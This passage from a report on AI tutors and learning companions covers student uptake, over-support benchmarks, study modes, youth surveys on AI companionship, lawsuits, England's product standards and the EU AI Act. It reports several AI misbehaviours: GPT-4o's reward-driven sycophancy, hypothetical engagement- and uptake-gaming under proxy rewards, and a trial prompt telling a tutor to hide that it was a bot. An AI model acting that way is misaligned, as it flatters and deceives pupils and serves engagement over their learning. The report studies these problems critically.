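| StudyChat | Ordinary chatbot, university students | 1.67 | −0.02 |
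| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot, university students | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four datasets come from benchmarks, where the learner nearly always goes along with the tutor. Uptake was lower and varied much more in the deployed chatbots. A tutor trained or tested only on the benchmarks would rarely encounter a student who changes the subject or asks for something else.

The real pupils in QATD2k followed their human tutors as closely as simulated pupils did, so the difference isn't simply between real and simulated learners. Neagu and colleagues plausibly suggest that students can ignore a chatbot more easily than a person without seeming rude or incapable. But older students may just be more used to deciding what they need. All four datasets with low uptake come from universities, and all five with high uptake come from school-level teaching. CoMTA has the only school-level chatbot, but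 its developers selected its chats as examples of effective use, so those chats can't show which explanation is right.

Students tended to follow tutors more when the tutors scaffolded more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.35 for the guiding chatbots and 0.31 for the ordinary ones). The student's behaviour could also influence the tutor's. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, then gave it. The demand would lower the uptake score and the reply would lower the scaffolding score, even though the scaffolding had not caused the student's behaviour.

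### When ignoring the tutor is a good sign

Neagu and colleagues warn against treating low uptake as bad for learning. In a chat from CoMTA, a student recognised a quadratic equation, and the tutor asked for the quadratic formula. The student instead asked whether the "a*c method", which solves the equation by factorising, would work. This reply scored −0.5 for uptake, although comparing methods is what a mathematics teacher would hope for. In a chat from MathsChat, the chatbot wrote out a full solution. The student replied with their own values for the roots, perhaps to check them, and this reply scored −1.

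Research on help-seeking distinguishes asking for just enough help to carry on from asking the tutor to do the task. Students doing either may ignore the tutor's question, and it is often impossible to tell which they are doing from the chat alone. A request for the answer might come from a student who has made no attempt or from one who has been stuck for two hours.

High uptake can be just as misleading. Under the scoring rules, a student who answers a question with "I don't know" counts as purely following the tutor and scores +1. If a developer rewarded uptake in training, the tutor could raise its score by asking questions that are easy to go along with, much as tutors rewarded for the next correct answer learned to ask less of students.

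The scores are also only moderately reliable. Two human raters agreed with 78.9% of the uptake scores they reviewed, but GPT-5-mini had already given those scores, and it is easier to agree with an existing score than to reach the same one independently.

### Moments to help and moments to hold back

Whether a student should have followed the tutor depends on what the student needed at that point, which someone has to judge. Teachers made such judgements when they marked key moments for *When Help is Unhelpful*. Zhang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere built that paper's benchmark, TutorMoments, from 462 transcripts of remote tutoring, mostly in mathematics, between human tutors and American pupils in grades 2 to 7.

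In one case, a pupil started a new problem and said they didn't need help, but the tutor still walked them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher who read the transcript called this too much support, because the pupil had no chance to try the problem alone or show what they understood. Counting leaked answers would not detect this mistake, and a measure that rewards guiding questions might score the exchange highly.

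The table gives results for three of the seven models on 520 such moments, half calling for support and half for more challenge. It shows how often each model raised the challenge when teachers wanted it, and how often it avoided excessive support across all the moments, with either a simple request to tutor well or a detailed prompt about the balance:

| Tutor | Raised the challenge, simple prompt | Raised it, detailed prompt | Avoided excess, simple prompt | Avoided excess, detailed prompt |
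|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% | 46% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 71% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 53% | 17% | 67% |
| Human tutors | 18% | – | 50% | – |

These results may overstate the benefit of the detailed prompt, because the prompt described the behaviour that the scoring rewarded. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the scoring, and in a check against teachers' notes it detected only about 55% of the occasions when a tutor had raised the challenge. When several of the teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they were unanimous only 68% of the time.

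The human tutors gave too much support about half the time. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because the teachers picked out moments that included missed opportunities. Still, people commonly give too much help, so finding this habit in a model doesn't prove that preference training caused it.

### Two problems a week

Pupils do use some tutors regularly. Barshay reports on Goblins, a mathematics practice website that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, introduced to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud.

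Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with the Goblins tutor, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. This difference can't be counted as an effect of the tutor, because nobody assigned pupils to these groups at random. A pupil who misses a lot of school will solve fewer problems and probably also do worse on the test, whether or not the tutor helps. Some teachers gave Goblins to whole classes, some only to struggling pupils and some to nobody, so the groups may also have had different teaching.

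The usage figures don't depend on that comparison. Half of the pupils did at least two problems a week, whereas only about 5% of students use many educational products as recommended. But two problems a week is a low threshold. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, which is a more usual recommendation, and by that standard its usage was about as low as that of other products.

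Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, thinks pupils liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay suggests that teachers' control over assignments may also have helped. If so, much of the difference between Goblins and less popular tutors would come from teachers' involvement rather than the model's training.

### The tutor's objective or the student's incentives

These records support two explanations of why students so often get answers instead of practice. The first is the agent's objective. Companies train general assistants to be helpful, and the models in TutorMoments gave too much support when they had only a simple prompt. On this view, students learn to ask for answers because they get them. The strongest evidence is the Turkish trial. Pupils had the same exercises and prepared for the same exam, but the plain chatbot lowered their unaided scores and the one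 with safeguards didn't. Leakage benchmarks also support this explanation, since some models reveal answers under pressure much more readily than others.

The other explanation is that students respond sensibly to what their courses reward. Someone with homework due at midnight benefits from finishing it, and a tutor that withholds the answer is easy to replace with a general chatbot. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that almost all the Tennessee pupils tried Khanmigo and many tried to get answers from it. When it asked questions instead, they largely stopped using it, and a better training objective would not have helped those who had stopped.

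If this view is right, making a tutor stricter can improve its logs even if students seek answers as much as before. Suppose 100 students use a lenient tutor and 60 of them only want answers, so the answer-seeking share in the log is 60%. The developer then makes the tutor stricter, and 45 of those 60 move to another chatbot. Of the 55 students who remain, 15 only want answers, so the share falls to 27%. The developer would see a large improvement, even though the 45 who left now get their answers from the other chatbot.

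Neither explanation is complete. Maryland's assistant gave direct answers by default, yet Bartanen notes that only about 15% of students ever used it, so withheld answers can't be the only reason students ignore official tutors. The incentives view doesn't easily explain why many students ask ChatGPT to explain concepts, since a student who only wanted to finish would have little use for an explanation. The Turkish pupils were in class, so their results show that an agent's behaviour matters while students are using it, but not what students do at home when they can switch to another.

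The two causes can also reinforce each other. If a company trains on ratings from students who want to finish quickly, the students' incentives become part of the model's objective. Competition adds to this, because a company whose tutor withholds answers may lose users to one whose tutor provides answers.

Developers could retrain the tutor or change what students get credit for, depending on whether they think the tutor's objective or students' incentives matter more. Khan Academy is trying the second approach. Barshay reports that Khanmigo now appears automatically after a mistake, and that Sal Khan plans to count an answer corrected with its help as one of five correct answers. This gives students a reason to use the tutor, but also to click through its help without thinking. An increase in logged messages would not distinguish thoughtful use from clicking through.

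### Study modes as a test

Study modes in general chatbots could help separate the two explanations, because students can choose between a guiding tutor and an ordinary assistant in the same product. ChatGPT has study mode, Google's Gemini has Guided Learning and Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode. *TeachLM* describes an informal 2025 test of all three, with dozens of conversations typed by hand. The modes sometimes gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and missed the student's context. The testers couldn't repeat this on a large scale, because none of the modes was available through an interface that let software send the messages.

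The companies have published little about how students use these modes. OpenAI launched study mode with three enthusiastic comments from college students and no usage figures, and it has apparently not published how many students choose it, how long they stay in it or how often they turn it off. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated such modes systematically in live classrooms.

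The closest published figures come from a different kind of product. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant for three computer science courses with general, homework and practice modes. Students held 53.79% of their conversations in homework mode and used practice mode less. But the assistant prompted students to switch to homework mode when it detected a homework question and had no similar prompt for practice mode, so the figures reflect its design as well as students' choices.

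OpenAI tested effects on learning in a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Microeconomics students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those using traditional online resources, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time*. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that the neuroscience students showed no such gain. OpenAI acknowledges that the important question is whether gains last, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no long-term results had been published.

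This study can't settle the dispute. Its comparison group used ordinary online resources, so the reported gain doesn't show whether study mode teaches better than standard ChatGPT. The students were also preparing for an exam, which gave them a reason to learn, while the dispute is mainly about homework, where students are often rewarded for handing something in.

A more useful experiment would vary the agent and the incentive separately. Researchers could randomly assign students to have either study mode or the ordinary assistant open by default. They could also randomly assign classes to receive marks for homework or only for a supervised quiz on the same material. Everyone would take an unaided test some weeks later. The results might look like this, with invented average scores out of 100:

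| Default assistant | Marks for homework | Marks only for the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 50 | 58 |
| Study mode | 51 | 64 |

Here, study mode adds one point when homework earns marks and six when only the quiz does. Marking only the quiz adds eight points with the ordinary assistant and 13 with study mode. Incentives would then matter more than the agent, but a good tutor would still help once students had a reason to use it. If study mode instead added six points under both marking schemes, the case for blaming the agent would be much stronger. The NUMI trial in Tennessee had a similar structure, and Oreopoulos and colleagues found a benefit from the AI tutor only when pupils also had to get three answers in a row right. However, that trial compared pupils with and without a tutor, rather than two tutors with different objectives.

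The researchers would also need records from outside the assigned assistant, or they would miss students who moved to another one. This is feasible with students' consent, since *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* obtained students' ChatGPT histories. To test preference training in particular, they would have to replace study mode, which began as a set of instructions, with a separately trained model.

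Even without an experiment, the timing of students' choices could help explain why they turn study mode off. If they mostly turned it off just before deadlines and returned to it afterwards, that would suggest incentives were the reason. If they turned it off just as often while studying for their own interest, the reason would more likely be how the mode teaches.

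## Surveys, incident reports and official rules on learning companions

Many pupils stop using a tutor that won't give them answers. With a learning companion, the worry is that pupils may keep coming back because they like its company, whether or not they learn anything. The evidence on companions is more limited than the evidence on tutoring. It consists mainly of surveys, a few lawsuits and one company's account of a training mistake, and most of it concerns general chatbots rather than products sold for learning.

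### What turns a tutor into a companion

A companion has a persona, remembers the user, talks about feelings and is built for repeated contact. Users can chat about their day, talk through feelings, design a character with chosen traits, or role-play with characters from favourite books and games, according to Robb's slides about a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.

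These features can also help a tutor teach. A tutor with a memory can return to a mistake the pupil made with negative numbers last Tuesday. It can also remember that the pupil quarrelled with a friend and ask about that before starting the algebra, though teaching algebra doesn't require it. A product can therefore become a companion gradually, as its developer adds a name, then a memory, then a friendly question at the start of each session.

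### Time spent and approval as objectives

Time spent is an attractive proxy objective because every product already records it. Suppose that after each session a pupil returns for another with probability $p$. The expected number of sessions, counting the first, is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles this from 5 to 10. A model rewarded for the number of sessions would learn to favour any remark that brings the pupil back, such as a promise to continue a shared story tomorrow, and to avoid telling a pupil they can now manage alone. A tutor that taught the topic in three sessions and then withdrew its help, as good scaffolding requires, would get a lower reward than one that kept the pupil for ten.

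Return visits have some value as a measure, since a pupil who never opens Khanmigo can't learn from it. But they don't show whether a pupil came back to study the next topic or because no one else was awake to talk to. Companies rarely publish whether they train models on time spent, so harm from such training remains mostly hypothetical.

Training on user approval is better documented. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

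An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the total reward for a comment on a pupil's essay is

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

An honest comment scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest comment gets the higher total reward when $w$, the weight on users' ratings, is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours the flattering comment, even though the main signal still ranks the two correctly.

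OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

This is good evidence that users' approval can help change a widely used model within a single update. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated, and the company wrote only that they had probably amplified the shift. There is also no direct evidence about learning, because nobody measured what pupils did with the flattering replies during the few days they were available.

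The case matters for schools mainly because of how developers build tutors. A tutor built as a prompt on top of a general model can behave differently when that model changes, even if nobody edits the prompt. A company that asked pupils to rate a companion's replies would collect the same kind of signal from people less able to tell when praise is undeserved. A trial that measured only whether pupils liked the new version would probably have approved it too.

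### How many pupils use AI for company

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that campaigns for digital rights. Between June and August 2025, CDT surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. CDT defined "back-and-forth conversations" with AI as typing information into an interactive system, most often a chatbot, and receiving responses.

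In the previous school year, 42% of the students reported that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. The figure was also 42% each for mental health support and escaping from real life, 19% for a romantic relationship, and 64% for tutoring or feedback on a subject.

The words "or a friend" make these figures hard to interpret. Suppose only 10% of students used AI as a companion, and each respondent answered for themselves and four friends. If the habit were spread at random, the share answering yes would be

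$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Friends tend to share habits and don't know everything about each other, so the true share is probably above 10%. But it could be far below 42%. The common claim that 42% of students have an AI companion misreports the question.

In CDT's survey, 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons said they did so on a device, tool or piece of software from their school. That includes students who open ChatGPT on a school laptop, so the figure isn't evidence that tutors bought by schools are turning into companions. But some schools do provide the equipment for these conversations and may have records of them.

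Where schools used AI in many ways, about 60% of students reported each of three personal uses of AI (companionship, mental health support and escape), compared with roughly a quarter where schools used it in few ways or none. School use might lead to personal use as pupils become comfortable with chatbots in class. However, the same students reported both school and personal use, and a student who is keen on AI will probably notice more of it in lessons and among friends.

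A later survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), asked children only about themselves. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% (about 32% of all the children) had at some point used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Only 13% of AI users did so at least once a week.

When asked whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. A chatbot was a more common first choice among children who often felt lonely (14%) and those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 (16%). A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

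The most quoted survey on companions produced a much higher figure. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, and 72% had used an "AI companion". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) gives the definition as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include general tools such as ChatGPT. The survey's introduction excluded homework helpers, but Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might still have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. He thought many teenagers were probably using companions even if the figure was somewhat inflated.

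Several other surveys asked about emotional support without mentioning companionship. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5* reports a University of Ottawa study of pupils in four Canadian school boards. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationwide American study, in which 63% of those who had sought such help from a chatbot had told nobody. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) covers young people who reported mental health struggles. Their answers depend heavily on the question:

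| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Any use of an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Laird and colleagues | Grades 9–12 | A friend or companion, by them or a friend | 42% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Nelson Voice | Grades 4–12, Ontario | Help with feelings or advice on relationships | 21% |
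| HealthDay | Ages 12–21 | Help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| The Jed Foundation | Young people with mental health struggles | Mental health support | 12% |

The narrower survey questions give a more useful estimate. Between a tenth and a third of young people have probably taken a personal problem to a chatbot, and a much smaller share do so regularly. None of these questions distinguishes learning companions from general chatbots.

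### What the surveys can't show

Surveys of this kind measure how common a behaviour is but can't show what it causes. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or not at all. Lonely children might turn to AI, heavy use might leave less time for friends, or something else, such as moving to a new school, might cause both loneliness and heavy use. Common Sense Media makes the same point and calls for more research.

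A larger study by the Jed Foundation (JED), an American mental health charity, has the same problem. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, cautioned that this may be because distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link may run both ways. The 5,500 students also came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with JED, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so they may not be typical.

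Wide use doesn't imply strong attachment either. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises another survey of 1,211 young people, in which only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot" and 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Many seem to treat AI as a tool, but averages can hide a small group who depend on it heavily and who matter most for this risk.

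CDT asked teachers and parents what concerned them about students regularly holding conversations with AI. Of eight possible outcomes, weaker academic skills was the most common concern, cited by 71% of teachers and 63% of parents. An emotional connection with AI was the least common, cited by 39% and 42%.

### Lawsuits over general chatbots

The best-known cases of alleged harm to minors involve general-purpose products. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received replies that deepened his isolation. The company denied responsibility and argued in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. CDT's report cites The New York Times' coverage of the case.

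An earlier lawsuit concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued its maker over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the characters. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no court decided whether the app had caused his death. According to Robb's slides, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after such lawsuits.

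In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from engagement.

These cases show that the risk deserves attention, but a complaint contains one side's allegations, and a few cases can't establish how often such harm occurs or that preference training caused it. For schools, the most relevant detail is the Raine family's claim that their son's use began with homework. If that is right, a product's label offers limited protection, because a pupil can start confiding in any chatbot.

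### Persistence, confidence and practice without embarrassment

Supporters claim that learning companions help pupils persist, build confidence and practise without embarrassment. The more careful experiments mostly predate today's language models.

In 2017, Hae Won Park and colleagues at MIT had 40 children aged 5 to 9 solve puzzles with a robot playmate. The robot talked to some children about effort and challenge as ways to improve, and made neutral remarks to the others. The children who heard about effort and challenge tried harder on a difficult task. Both groups had a friendly robot, so the benefit came from what it said about effort and didn't require a closer bond. The study was small, and too short to show whether the children persisted weeks later.

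The closest evidence on confidence concerns frustration and anxiety. In 2010, Beverly Woolf and colleagues tested animated companions in mathematics software with about 100 pupils at two American high schools. A randomly chosen group had a companion that offered encouragement, and the rest used the software without one. Low-achieving pupils reported less frustration and anxiety after working with the companion. Because this result relies on self-reports, it is better evidence that companions can make mathematics more bearable than that they improve pupils' performance.

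The best evidence about embarrassment comes from adults. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people answered personal health questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did. Some pupils may likewise be less afraid to admit confusion to a computer. In CDT's survey, 38% of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something, though convenience could also explain that preference.

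If people speak more freely because they think nobody is judging them, giving a tutor a more human persona could weaken that benefit. A tutor with a less human persona might be better for a shy pupil.

Another problem is that researchers can easily mistake novelty for motivation in a study that lasts one afternoon. In 2017, Luke Fryer and colleagues followed 122 students in a 12-week language course who did speaking tasks with both a chatbot and a human partner. The students' interest in the chatbot tasks dropped after the first one, while their interest in the human tasks did not. Today's models are far better at conversation, so the drop might be smaller now.

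### England's product standards

The UK Department for Education has written the most specific rules on these risks. Its *Generative AI* product safety standards apply to England and are mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. According to the update history, the department first published them in January 2025 and on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* that Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, cited high-profile cases involving conversational AI when she announced the changes.

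The additions cover every feature that turns a tutor into a companion, as well as the pursuit of approval:

| Feature | What the department expects of products |
|---|---|
| Persona | No names, avatars or phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in short, clearly framed role play |
| Memory | Remember only what supports learning or what monitoring requires |
| Emotional talk | Don't prompt pupils for it; detect distress, direct them to people and alert safeguarding staff where necessary |
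| Repeated contact | Default time limits, including a hard limit that pupils can't bypass; no tricks to prolong a session |
| Approval | No flattery or sycophancy, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" |

These rules would exclude most companion apps from classrooms in England, and would also affect some of the tutors and agents that researchers have tested. The first Eedi trial took place before the additions, and its prompt told LearnLM to hide that it was a bot. The department now expects products not to deceive users. An AI classmate or story character would have to fit the exception for role play, which does not cover the rule against cultivating personal relationships.

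On cognitive development, the department expects tutors to start with hints or partial steps, ask for the learner's own attempt, and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. Products should also track how often pupils let the system do their thinking, and report this to teachers. Switching from a coaching mode to one that gives fuller answers should take some extra effort or require a teacher's approval. ChatGPT's study mode, which students could turn off mid-conversation when it launched, would probably not meet this requirement.

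In places, the standards go further than the evidence supports. They advise against complete worked examples except in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, although beginners tend to benefit most from such examples. The list of signs that a pupil is offloading work is also crude. It includes pasting text into an answer box, so a pupil who drafted an essay in a word processor and pasted it in would look like one who had copied it.

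The emotional rules involve a trade-off with privacy, because to notice dependence a product has to record how long each pupil uses it, watch for personal disclosures and flag worrying patterns such as a reluctance to end sessions. The department wants suppliers to store as little of this data as possible and restrict access to it. Even so, a pupil who confides in a tutor because it seems private may find that staff have been alerted. This is right when the pupil is in danger, but a pupil who was only complaining about a sibling may just switch to another chatbot.

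The standards mostly cover how a product behaves, not what its model was trained to maximise. But they expect suppliers to publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures, and not to design interactions that prolong use for engagement or revenue. A supplier could meet the ban on flattery by adding a prompt even if the underlying model still tended to flatter, and a short inspection might not reveal this tendency. Testing each new version before release, which the department also expects, is therefore essential for products built on someone else's model.

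These standards are guidance and are not legally binding on their own. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the additions, many of which reflected discussions with pupils, but suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. In November 2026, the department began consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government will run the scheme and may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026) but would not help a pupil who uses a general companion app at home.

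### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, but not from what they write.

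If a pupil types "I'm useless at this", a tutor is allowed to respond to the frustration. The tutor would break the ban if it used a webcam to detect the same frustration in the pupil's face and adjust its encouragement. The distress detection that England expects is therefore probably lawful in the EU when it relies on written words. Detecting distress from a pupil's tone of voice would need the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly.

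The ban covers AI that reads emotions but not AI that produces them, so it doesn't apply to a warm companion that never analyses a pupil's face or voice. Another provision prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That might cover a companion that drew a child into severe dependence, but almost certainly not one that only took up time the child could have spent practising.

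The Act also classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even when it is used to steer learning, so a tutor that marks answers and chooses the next topic could well be high-risk, while a companion that only chats probably isn't. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

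Those duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in education. Until then, a school in the EU that buys an adaptive tutor can't assume that its supplier has met them.
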